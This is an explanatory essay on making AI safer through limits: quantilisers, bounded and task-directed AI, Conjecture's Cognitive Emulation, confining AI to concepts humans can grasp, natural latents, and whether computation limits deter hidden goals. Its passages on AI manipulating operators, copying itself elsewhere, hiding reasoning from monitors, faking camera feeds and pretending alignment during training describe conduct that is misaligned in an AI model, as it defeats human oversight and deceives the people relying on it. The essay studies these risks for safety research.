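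A base can also look safe because large harms and large benefits cancel out. Suppose half of a person's ordinary decisions have hidden effects worth +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average is zero, but a quantiliser might select only from the harmful half. Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantiliser has no guarantee, while imitation still has one. MIRI lists this among the method's weaknesses. To avoid the problem, a designer would have to measure harms separately from benefits, which requires some idea of what the hidden effects are.

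Repeated decisions are a harder problem. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and its base is a coin toss. Always making a particular choice only doubles that choice's probability, but a particular sequence of 20 choices becomes about a million times as likely. The total harm still stays within the usual limit if the harm of each trade is independent of the others, but it can exceed that limit if the harm comes from the pattern of trades, as when many small purchases add up to control of a company.

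The remedy is to apply the quantiliser once to the whole sequence, but this makes it much weaker. Suppose an agent acts on 100 days and its daily scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Choosing from the top 1% each day raises the average daily score by about 2.7 standard deviations, but can make a harmful pattern 10²⁰⁰ times as likely. Choosing from the top 1% of whole 100-day plans limits that factor to 100, but raises the average daily score by only about 0.27 standard deviations. A compromise is to assume that the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each situation the agent enters. An efficient algorithm can then find the best policy with the same kind of guarantee, but the guarantee depends on that assumption.

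Some loss of performance is unavoidable. Selecting the top 1% is equivalent to making fewer than seven yes-or-no choices, and a quantiliser never takes an action that its base would never take. If only one plan in a billion from the base would cure a disease, a quantiliser needs q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and its limit on harm is then a billion times the base's. The most promising remedy is a more skilled base, in which good plans are common enough for mild selection to find them. Taylor also suggests applying the guarantee only to a specified domain where the system must have little impact, so that it can have more impact elsewhere.

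For moderate q, a quantiliser is easy to build by generating 1,000 responses, ranking them and picking one of the top ten at random. This takes 1,000 times the computation of a single response, and blind sampling soon becomes impractical as q gets smaller. A system that had learned to produce such choices directly would avoid the extra computation, but how to train one is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

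## Why would limiting an AI system make it safer?

Soft optimisation leaves a system's abilities intact and restricts how it uses them. Most other proposals for safety through limits would withhold some abilities altogether, so that a system with the wrong goal could do little harm in pursuing it. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe by itself only if it has certain abilities, such as planning over long periods, manipulating people and copying itself to other computers.
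2. Much of the work people want from AI does not need all of these abilities.
3. Developers can reliably withhold the ones it does not need.

If all three are true, people can have useful AI systems without first learning how to give them exactly the right goals. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes the attraction as avoiding a dangerous search altogether, rather than running it and trying to make sure the answer is safe. For example, if a system never looks for ways to influence its operators, nobody has to check its messages for subtle manipulation.

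### Which abilities does a catastrophe need?

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote in early 2025 at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, treats each ability as one dimension of a large space, where the dangerous region consists of combinations of abilities. A system that is brilliant at designing drugs but can't persuade anyone or write software has few ways to act against its operators. The same skill in chemistry is much more dangerous in a system that can also do those two things.

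If a catastrophe requires several abilities, withholding any one of them prevents it. Suppose it requires five, and each limit meant to withhold an ability has a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five limits fail is one in 100,000. But if the five abilities all come from one general ability to solve problems, the limits may all fail together, and the risk could be close to one in ten. Much of the disagreement about limits is over which case is more realistic.

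The premise is weaker when a person can supply what the system lacks. Someone who wants to make a poison needs only the chemistry from an AI system. Conjecture, an AI safety company whose proposal appears below, concedes that a malicious or negligent user could still do great damage with a limited system. Accidents are another exception, because a system that controls a chemical plant can cause a disaster without being able to deceive anyone.

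### Work that needs only limited ability

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky advocates considering AI systems that carry out limited tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a generally intelligent system that follows a series of human orders, each with a bounded goal, rather than pursuing long-term goals on its own. Such a system can ask its users questions before and during a task. Its designers also have less to specify. Telling a system to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects is difficult, but it may be easier than describing everything people value.

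A task-directed system needs only enough power for its tasks, whereas an autonomous one would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Designers can therefore limit a task-directed system's power and still have it do its tasks. But more resources and better thinking are instrumental goals in almost any task, so designers would have to stop the system from pursuing them wherever they would help. Arbital estimates that aiming for a task-directed system might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The approach also leaves people in charge of a powerful tool, which they may be tempted to misuse for as long as it exists. With an autonomous system, that temptation arises mainly during development.

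Eric Drexler proposes dividing work among separate AI services. In Mateusz's summary, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might translate a contract and another check its figures, and neither would need a goal that outlasts the job. A large collection of services may not be as limited as each of its members, but that is a separate question about where to draw the system's boundary.

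Mateusz's proposal, Bounded AI, sets two thresholds. Below the lower one, a system isn't capable enough to deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence. Above the upper one, it could have effects that are unlimited and impossible to interrupt. Mateusz calls the space between them the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities", and conjectures that systems within it can deliver the main benefits safely. Each system in the zone would be very good at some things and poor at others, so it would be useful only in certain domains.

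AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the post's example of a system already in the zone. It could remove some bottlenecks in biological research, and it will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. AlphaFold is good evidence that a system can be very good at one valuable task without general ability, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that are harder to define. It only has to predict a structure from a given protein, and biologists do the rest of the research.

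A more ambitious example is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or on organoids, small lab-grown models of organs. It has to read the scientific literature, design experiments and correct faults as they run. It should not be good at modelling human psychology, or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. A trustworthy outside party would check every experiment before the assistant ran it. The assistant would also favour drugs similar to those people have already tested, much as a quantiliser stays close to its base distribution.

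Mateusz wants the developers of each system to state how large its effects can be and how easily people can interrupt those effects, both inside and outside its domain. Interruption is a second defence in case the limits on the system's ability are looser than intended. It works only if people notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable and can still stop them.

### Withholding knowledge of human minds

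As part of Yudkowsky's approach, Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that understands material objects and technology very well but may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, from a time when, according to Arbital, it was unprestigious for scientists to talk about people's internal mental details.

Limiting an AI's ability to model minds is meant to avoid several dangers. An AI without a detailed model of its programmers would find it harder to manipulate them. It also could not simulate a person so accurately that the simulation was conscious and could suffer. If the limit covered the AI's own mind, improving itself would be harder too. The AI might still invent technology powerful enough to change the world's situation, so this is one of the few candidates for a limit that improves safety without making the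 system useless.

One possible design lets an AI rewrite itself but requires it to recognise when a problem becomes one about minds, and then to use an approved model. This is difficult because human minds influence so much of the world. Forecasting electricity demand, for instance, involves predicting when people will cook dinner. The AI would have to detect every such case, including indirect ones, and keep the restriction when it rewrites itself.

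The other design is an AI that doesn't improve itself and uses only algorithms its designers understand, with human monitors approving each new subject it models. This could require a lot of monitoring. Arbital considers an AI that tries to open a new area of human modelling once per second, or 86,400 times a day. If each request took a minute to check, the job would need 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

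Preventing an AI from modelling minds would also make some safety problems harder. An AI that knows little about minds can't help much with working out what people value, or with understanding what its users meant by an order. It would still need most of the other safeguards for a task-directed AI. A commenter on the page also objects that if a system becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably cause trouble in some other way. A supporter could answer that a second barrier is still useful when nobody can be sure that the first has worked. This is reasonable if the barrier leaves the system nearly as useful, but a ban on modelling minds would make it much less useful.

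### Staying within the human range

Other proposals would limit an AI to human ability. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy suggested restricting a general AI's computing power and memory, or making it worse at particular tasks, so that its performance matches a person's. They surveyed human intellectual limits to help choose the restrictions.

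Capping an AI system's hardware will not by itself produce human-like performance. A pocket calculator has far less memory than a person but is much better at long division. A designer would therefore have to measure and limit performance on each task, including tasks nobody has thought to test.

Conjecture tried to reach the human range by changing how systems are built. Its February 2023 proposal, Cognitive Emulation, aims for "predictably boundable systems", meaning systems whose abilities developers can know in advance. Developers of large language models can predict roughly how a model's error will fall as they add data and computation, but not which new abilities will appear. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. A developer who doesn't know what a system can do can't tell when it has become dangerous.

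Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands how. Most modern machine learning is Magic in this sense, and so is much of human intuition. Conjecture proposes using as little Magic as possible and keeping track of where it is. The model for this is the programming language Rust, which normally prevents certain dangerous memory errors. Programmers who need to switch off that protection have to mark that code as "unsafe", so anyone looking for such an error knows where to start.

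Conjecture's emulations should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". They would copy the steps of human reasoning without simulating a brain, and ordinary code or a neural network could carry out each step. Conjecture's test is that an organisation could replace its human members with emulations without drastically changing how it behaves. Laws and institutions assume that everyone involved has roughly human abilities, so they should keep working if the emulations do too.

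A critic replied in the comments that human institutions are not reliably safe either, citing the race between AI companies. Conjecture claims only that people know fairly well when human thinking works and how badly it tends to fail. Even that claim may not hold for an emulation that runs much faster than a person or in thousands of copies, because no society has experience with human-like thinking under those conditions.

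Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) turned the idea of limiting AI systems into design rules. Under these rules, developers should avoid uncapped scaling, autonomous agents or swarms, large black boxes, and training a whole system end to end without supervision. They should instead build libraries of human-level routines, each using a model trained for a specific task, with a person involved. If this worked, the main danger would shift from misalignment to misuse.

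Conjecture mostly went on to build programming tools. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) describes a platform called Tactics and an early version of a programming language called CTAC, both for writing programs that call a language model for particular steps. The code shows where a program relies on a model, much as Rust code labels its unsafe parts, but the model itself remains a black box.

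Leahy and Alfour were encouraged by Voyager, an earlier system in which GPT-4 plays the computer game Minecraft by writing small programs that later programs can reuse. People can read and test these programs before they run. But Voyager's collection soon became untidy, with programs for jobs as narrow as mining exactly five pieces of coal. Leahy and Alfour considered the task of keeping a growing collection orderly to be a major unsolved part of their plan.

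Conjecture also proposed "Empty Language Models", which would first learn patterns of reasoning without facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model concluded from each. Of everything in the roadmap, such a model would come closest to having abilities that its developers had chosen. Conjecture could not afford to build one, and studied smaller changes to existing models instead. Cognitive Emulation was the last of the roadmap's five phases, although some work on it had begun. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, the company's co-founder and chief executive, announced that Conjecture was closing. The closure is little evidence about whether Cognitive Emulation could work, but the most important parts of the idea remain untested.

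### Can developers withhold one ability and keep the rest?

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that general ability may not divide into removable parts. According to Arbital, a general AI uses the same methods of learning and planning to think about cars and planes, with no handcrafted module for each, so nobody can set the two abilities to different levels. Designers need to know how a system works internally before they can tell which abilities are easy to separate. Arbital criticises proposals to make AI less ambitious by removing its "drive" or "emotion", because an agent that maximises expected utility may have no such part.

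Removing a dangerous ability can also remove a useful one, which looks like a serious problem in one of Mateusz's examples. An AI software engineer should be good at writing and testing software but unable to deliberately introduce security holes. However, anyone who can find and repair a security hole knows what one looks like. Withholding that ability would make the engineer much less useful, so in cases like this developers would have to restrict the system's access and check its code instead.

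Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that can cause unacceptable damage. Examples are self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy. Such domains are common, and the benefits tempt people to be too optimistic about safety.

In reply to the objection, Mateusz points out that abilities are separable to some extent. OpenAI's o1 could answer questions at PhD level but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, and it was worse than the older GPT-4o at some language tasks. In people, dyslexia and dyscalculia impair one kind of thinking without affecting general intelligence. But people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core of ability. Mateusz leaves open how far either fact about people applies to machines.

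Mateusz also argued in the post that general-purpose language models had had a limited effect on the economy and, quoting another writer, that they hadn't yet done anything important. This suggested that broad knowledge did not bring mastery of particular fields, so some of the separation would exist without developers having to create it. General-purpose models have since become much better at specialised work such as programming and mathematics, so developers can no longer count on that separation.

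Mateusz expected that the separation that arises without deliberate effort might disappear, but argued that developers could still shape a model's abilities on purpose. A model for drug research, for example, doesn't need to learn about politics or society. Limiting knowledge this way is more plausible for a model trained from the start on selected material than for a general model with some knowledge removed afterwards. Experiments on removing knowledge give a better indication of what removal can achieve.

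The post also makes the odder suggestion of training a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker model would translate its answers into English, but only if they were about medical research. If the scientific AI escaped, it would have trouble manipulating people who couldn't read its messages, and a sudden appearance of Sumerian on the internet would be suspicious. Mateusz doesn't present this as a serious plan. The idea does avoid the problem of dividing up general intelligence, because it leaves the AI's reasoning intact and withholds only a language the AI could use to manipulate people.

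Even a successful separation may not last. A system can cross the upper threshold if it learns, if it modifies itself or if its owners move it to a new domain. It might also hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it, who then could not interrupt it in time.

### Wrong goals and inconsistent failures

The case for withholding abilities is mainly about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. If limited systems usually fail in a muddled way instead, that danger may be smaller than it looks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they fail. They ran each model many times on the same problem and divided its error into two parts:

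error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which is consistent across runs, and variance, which comes from differences between runs. One measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that is variance.

Suppose two models write code that has to pass ten tests. The first fails the same two tests in every run. The second fails each test one time in five, at random. Both fail 20% of the tests on average, but the first has an incoherence of zero and the second 80%.

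Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, coding problems and safety questionnaires. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder problems take longer. But among answers to the same question, the longer half were also more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

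The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to fail less consistently, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks were trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The larger networks had less bias (consistent error) and less variance (inconsistent error), but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The study therefore doesn't show that weaker models are more incoherent. A developer who makes a model smaller can't count on its failures being inconsistent rather than systematic.

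A model can also fail consistently without pursuing a wrong goal. If it lacks a concept that a test requires, it may fail that test every time, and the measure counts this as bias. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objectives in their tasks matched what the designers intended. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. The study therefore gives little reassurance about models that have learned to pursue a flawed score.

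Incoherent failures, which Hägele and colleagues compare to industrial accidents, can be dangerous too, and they are harder to find by testing than consistent ones. A failure that occurs in one run in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 tests, while one that occurs in every run appears in the first test. Averaging the answers from many runs reduces variance, but a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Keeping tasks short might help, but cutting off a model's reasoning might not, since larger reasoning budgets made most of the tested models slightly more coherent. Limits on what a system can affect contain the damage from both systematic and random failures.

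### Competition and decisive work

Even if limits work, developers may refuse them. The commenter who criticised the ban on modelling minds thought it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. Conjecture admitted that its approach would be slower than the usual one. It gave the example of chess, where Deep Blue needed much specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, in some ways a simpler system.

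Tool AI, which Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2012, is a precedent for bounded AI. A tool would work out which action best served a purpose and show the result to a person, as a map application suggests a route. Critics replied that systems able to act for themselves would be more useful in many fields, so people would have an incentive to build those instead. Companies have since built many such agents. Bounded AI is meant to reduce that incentive by allowing a system to act for itself within a narrow domain.

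The need for human supervision is another drawback. In an exchange on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a task-directed AI needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He suggested a variant that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would say. This variant should fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original design would also have failed.

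Yudkowsky (2015) replied that this is true "so long as nothing goes wrong". If the system asks a person only one question in 100, that person has not seen the previous 99 and may answer differently from someone who has followed the work throughout. He also thought that a cautious AI could make a burrito with few side effects even if it could not predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI-made burritos. If predicting this well is much harder than being cautious, the extra supervision may be worthwhile.

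Neither design stops other developers from building unlimited systems. A commenter on the Bounded AI post argued that many groups will eventually be able to build a dangerous AI, and that one of them will. On this view, a limited system matters only if it can perform an act decisive enough to change the situation, which Arbital calls a pivotal act. A system capable of that may already be above Mateusz's upper threshold. A reply under the post said that the risks people are willing to take depend partly on which kinds of AI are available, so safe and profitable alternatives could make the race less attractive. Governments could also require developers in high-risk domains to specify the limits on their systems. Both approaches depend on cooperation that limiting a single system can't produce.

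Conjecture hoped to use human-level systems to speed up research on aligning more powerful ones, before anyone deployed a general AI. Mateusz allows automating only those subtasks of AI safety research that people can reliably oversee or verify, because people understand the subject too poorly to set reliable limits in it. How much limited systems could reduce the danger from unlimited ones therefore depends on how much of that research people can split into such subtasks.

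## Could an AI system be confined to concepts that humans can grasp?

Withholding dangerous abilities one at a time requires someone to list them in advance. Limiting an AI system to concepts that people can grasp might make the list unnecessary, if ordinary work needs only those concepts while cheating and manipulation need ones that are harder to grasp. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues informally that this is broadly true. Commenters on the post raised problems that any such limit would face.

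### Ranking variables by how easily people grasp them

Q Home's premise is that people, by default, care only about variables they could in principle easily comprehend or optimise. A variable can be anything that changes, such as the position of a ball or how hungry someone is. People in the past could not have valued something that was too hard for them to comprehend or influence. New values grow out of old ones, so a person who cares about a subtle form of fairness does so because it resembles simpler forms. On this argument, the things people care about cannot be arbitrarily complicated, even though the laws of physics may be.

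To comprehend a variable here means to understand how it normally behaves, without necessarily knowing what it is made of. For example, cave dwellers could easily control how many stone knives they had. Those knives were made of quantum waves, so the cave dwellers were also controlling the number of knives made of quantum waves, without knowing that quantum waves existed.

The ranking depends on a few properties, which Q Home illustrates with a green ball in someone's field of view. The ball is easy to follow if it moves continuously, smoothly and slowly, and does not have countless parts. Variables that best fit these properties form a class V₁, those that fit slightly less well form V₂, and so on up to Vₙ, which contains the hardest ideas that people find at all intuitive. Actions get a similar ranking, and a variable is easy to control if simple actions reliably change it. For example,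 hunger is easier to control than anger.

By this ranking, people are most likely to care about a diamond as a solid object, or about how it looks. They are less likely to care about its individual atoms, which are too small to handle, and least likely to care about quantum entanglements between those atoms and other objects.

Q Home compares the search for such variables to a trick for cheating at computer games. A player who wants unlimited lives scans the game's memory, loses a life and discards every stored number that did not fall. The player then gains a life and discards any that did not rise. After a few rounds, only a handful of numbers remain, one of which controls the lives. Similarly, a designer might find the variables people care about by discarding those that don't change according to simple rules.

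### The stone-piling robot

Suppose a very intelligent robot has to pile up stones, and its score depends on what several cameras show. The designers want a real pile, which the robot can make by walking to the stones, picking them up and putting them down. This involves the positions of a few solid objects, which are among the easiest variables to comprehend and control. The robot could also earn its score by hacking the cameras and sending a fake video, but that involves software and image data, which are much harder variables. If the robot may optimise only through the easy variables, it can still become very good at piling stones, but it can't fake the video.

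The limit could also help the robot notice tampering by someone else. If another agent hacks the cameras, the robot's moves with the stones stop affecting the score. Nothing in the robot's simple model of the world explains this change, so the robot can report the problem or stop.

This depends on cheating being harder than the task, which it often isn't. The robot could build a small pile close to a lens, so that it looks large, or lean a board with stones glued to it in front of a camera. Both tricks require reasoning only about the positions of solid objects. The cheats in Carey's experiments with quantilisers, such as leaning forward, were just as simple.

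Q Home excludes such cases by assuming that the designers choose the score "with minimal competence" and that the environment is fairly stable. The exclusion depends largely on the first assumption. A score is competently chosen in this sense only if no simple trick satisfies it, and designers overlooking such tricks is a common cause of the Goodhart effect. The limit would still make the designers' job easier, because they would have to think of tricks with boards and lenses but not of every possible attack on the cameras' software.

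The post also considers a task that is as hard as cheating. For example, if the only stones belong to an enemy, the robot must hack the enemy's cameras to take them. Q Home would allow harder variables only in that part of the environment, and have the robot keep their effects from spreading. But the robot would then know how to fake a video, and only a rule would stop it from faking its own. In Foster's terms, the limit would change from what the robot can do to what it is authorised to do.

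### A chain of models, each checking the next

A system that can represent only the positions of solid objects is not much use for medicine or physics. Q Home therefore proposes a series of models, M₁ to Mₙ, in which M₁ consists of variables from V₁, M₂ of variables from V₂, and so on. People would check the simplest models directly, including for hidden goals acquired in training. Each model would then check the next, slightly more complex one.

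Two neighbouring models may describe the same thing differently, so the check begins with a translation. Suppose the simpler model has to protect a diamond, which it treats as a single basic object, while the next model represents the world as clouds of atoms. The check has three steps:

1. Find the cloud of atoms that corresponds to the diamond.
2. Work out which of the complex model's plans would preserve that cloud.
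3. If a plan does something strange to the cloud, check whether this is necessary to preserve it.

Q Home expects the third step to be hard and thinks it may need a new insight. The simpler model does not have to understand everything in the plan. For example, a patient who knows no physiology can still understand a doctor who says that a change is necessary to keep them alive. If the doctor admits that they never considered whether the change is necessary, the patient knows enough to object.

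Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and others had earlier suggested a sequence of gradually more complex predictors. The main problem was that there might be fundamentally different ways to predict the world, with no small step from one to another. Q Home argues that the ranking has no large gaps, so designers can avoid such jumps. But small steps require many checks, and if each of 100 checks has an independent 1% chance of failing, at least one will fail about 63% of the time.

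The last model, Mₙ, is supposed to have at least human-level intelligence, because it can reason about any concept that people find even minimally intuitive. It is also supposed to be able to know things that people do not, without being arbitrarily smarter than they are. This argument treats limits on concepts and limits on computation as the same thing. A model with every human concept may still use them badly, like the chess player with only ten seconds per move. It may also combine familiar concepts much faster than any person, so the concept limit alone does not show that its ability stays near the human level.

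The steps of the proposal have very different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People care only about variables they could comprehend or control | Argued from how values develop |
| A few simple properties capture ease of comprehension | Argued from introspection, with examples but no formal definition |
| The ranking has no large gaps | Argued from introspection, with no formal measure of a gap |
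| A system limited to simple variables cannot cheat | Argued from examples, assuming a competent score and a stable environment |
| The AI forms its concepts in a language that shows how complex they are | Assumed, with no definition of the language |
| Each model's concepts can be matched automatically to the next model's | Inferred from the ranking, with no procedure |
| The last model reaches at least human-level intelligence | Argued in a sentence, with no proof |

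Q Home describes the work as philosophical and conceptual, and accepts that a proof would require a full formalisation. Q Home also does not know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks, which is a serious gap because the most capable AI systems are neural networks.

### Do people care about things they cannot grasp?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop logical induction, objected in the comments that people often value things nobody fully understands. A friend, for example, is another mind that can always surprise you, which is part of the point of friendship. People who seek fun are also often looking for something they do not yet understand.

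Q Home replied that in such cases people care about comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things. For example, a person who wants a pseudorandom generator to produce a particular number has to understand how it works, but a person who wants nobody to tamper with it does not. Similarly, a person can want a friend's mind left alone without understanding how it works.

This is a good answer when the AI only has to leave something alone. But Benson-Tilsen thinks that an AI capable of killing everyone would have to do a lot of novel thinking, and that values would need to keep their meaning as the AI's concepts changed. Protecting a diamond still has a fairly clear meaning once the AI describes the diamond as atoms, but it is much less clear which changes to a friend's brain, described as atoms, would end the friendship.

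David Manheim gave the example of cooking, which people improved for thousands of years without understanding the chemistry of food or how the brain works. Q Home answered that people could understand the experience of taste, and that caring about this experience is different from caring about the chemicals that produce it.

Still, judgements about taste, the quality of a film or whether a being is conscious depend on opaque machinery in the brain. Q Home concedes that this conflicts with the claim that a few simple properties capture ease of comprehension, but does not consider the conflict fatal. People remember experiences poorly, have limited control over them and cannot access one another's, so an AI should need to know little about the machinery to respect people's values. For example, it can follow an instruction not to interfere with human brains without knowing what makes a film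 good.

Manheim was not persuaded. People can judge the options they have tried, but he thinks that simple extrapolation from those judgements gets worse as options become less familiar. Q Home wants to avoid extrapolation by drawing a box around human values and telling the AI not to disturb what is inside. This might work for an AI that operates a mine, but an AI that talks to people changes their minds with every conversation. Judging whether a particular message informs or manipulates them may also depend on opaque machinery.

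### Paint, holograms and a shared ranking

Q Home would also use the ranking to decide which side effects are acceptable. An AI told to make all cars pink would be allowed to paint them, but not to create a pink illusion by arranging water droplets in the air, because individual droplets are harder to comprehend and control than spots of paint. It would be acceptable for people to notice that the cars are pink, but not for the colour to influence them subliminally.

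Charlie Steiner pointed out in the comments that there may be no single scale of complexity. An illusion that is complicated for a person may be simple in the AI's own representation, just as a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Ease of control also depends on technology. An agent starting from nothing could probably learn to manipulate people before it could recreate the supply chain behind pink paint. If existing technology counts, then once holograms are cheap and widely available, they will be an easy way to make cars look pink.

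In reply, Q Home accepted that there are several scales but argued that people and AI systems share all of them, so designers can use any one. Q Home proposed starting with properties that people certainly find easy and gradually relaxing that requirement. If making paint turned out to be as hard to comprehend as manipulating people, Q Home argued, the AI should either not make paint or keep the process almost perfectly isolated from people.

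Confining an AI system to concepts that humans can grasp protects people but gives up some benefits, because many useful products depend on processes that are hard to understand. What people can grasp can also change, as when grandmasters learned new concepts from a chess program.

### Rebuilding a forbidden concept

Even a good ranking would fail if an AI could think about something without using the forbidden concept for it. Benson-Tilsen described this difficulty in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022). A mind can plan how to move a coffee cup by calculating paths for an object of a certain shape and density, without connecting the object to the idea of coffee. The substitute concept can be hard to recognise because it may be incomplete, spread across several skills or put together only when needed.

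People once had separate concepts of the morning star and the evening star, not knowing that both were Venus. An observer who watched only for thoughts about the morning star would have missed their thoughts about Venus as the evening star. Benson-Tilsen expects that a mind punished for thinking about something would, by default, look for another way to understand it and so develop substitute concepts. A stone-piling robot without the concept of a video feed might still learn that pressing a certain sequence of buttons raises its score.

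Q Home answers that the AI, unlike an ordinary trained network, would form its concepts in a special language that lets designers measure each concept's complexity. A harmful substitute would then be too complex to pass.

This works only if the measure covers combinations of concepts. Each logic gate in a computer is extremely simple, but enough of them together can run any program. A limit on single concepts would therefore let an AI build almost anything from permitted parts. A limit on combinations would prevent this, but it might also forbid long, harmless plans, such as building a house.

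Benson-Tilsen concluded that asking for a restricted language that still leaves the AI useful is "almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem". Q Home more or less agreed, but argued that the ranking is a specific idea for designing such a language.

### Do different minds share concepts?

Designers might not have to impose human concepts if AI systems learn them anyway. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. Q Home's principle does not require the hypothesis to be true, because the things people care about could have simple definitions even if no other kind of mind would form the same concepts. But if it is true, matching one model's concepts to another's should be easier.

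Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when such a match is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each person's hidden variable accounts for everything that links the two observations. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions, where H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing X:

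P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The first condition requires the observations to be independent once Λ is known. The second requires either observation alone to be enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it in any region of the container, and once you know it, the detailed state of one region gives you almost no further information about a distant one.

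If Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it. Alice can work out Λ from either observation alone, so the observations share that information, and Bob's variable must contain everything they share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has this guarantee only if her variable is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice must be able to work out hers from each observation alone.

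The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Any variable that fully explains the link between the batches must then determine the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

Natural latents do not always exist. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two towns, and their weather matches on three days out of four. Knowing one town's weather never makes the other's certain, so no informative variable can be worked out from the first town's weather alone and also from the second's alone. Alice may explain the link by weather fronts, while Bob uses the first town's weather as his variable, and Bob can't work out from his variable whether there was a front. The theorem therefore gives designers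 a test for whether a particular concept will translate, but it doesn't guarantee that concepts such as manipulation will pass.

The evidence about real systems is mixed. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that AI models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of this apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Models with more dimensions can look similar by chance, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers to compare when they report only the best match.

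To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. For example, if the raw score is 0.5 and the threshold from shuffling is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

The study compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. The correction reduced the correlation between the language models' ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether two models give each item the same ten nearest neighbours. More capable models therefore agreed more about which items are close to one another, but not about how close they are.

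This supports a weaker form of convergence, though later work disputes how to interpret it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Another critique is that models share only coarse structure, based on a collapse in neighbour overlap on larger datasets. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) responds that at least part of the collapse occurs because a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance when there are more items. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items, but only the closest 0.001% of a million.

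*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares the internal representations of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones, so much of it seems to come from the models' common design. The lower score for trained models need not mean that training makes concepts less alike, because raw CKA scores can be high for reasons unrelated to learned concepts. The trained models also differed in how they reasoned about inputs that they represented similarly. An AI might therefore represent a diamond much as people do and still protect it with a plan that nobody could understand.

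## Would tight limits on computation prevent hidden goals?

Tight limits on computation probably wouldn't prevent hidden goals on their own, but they might make one kind less likely. A model might behave well during training only because doing so helps it pursue a different goal later. Such a model has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, then keep checking whether to stop. A model with the intended goal can skip this reasoning, so training that strongly favoured fast or small models should favour it.

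Other hidden goals need no such reasoning. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of an agent trained to collect a gold coin in a computer game. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. Going right probably takes less computation than looking for the coin, so a penalty on computation would not remove this goal, but moving the coin around during training would. However, varied training does not expose a model that only pretends to have the intended goal, because it behaves just like a model that has it. Which of these two models emerges depends on what else the training process favours, such as speed or simplicity.

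### The smallest circuit for a task

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can contain an optimiser with its own goal, which solves the problem only as a means to that goal. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops, so its number of gates measures its total computation.

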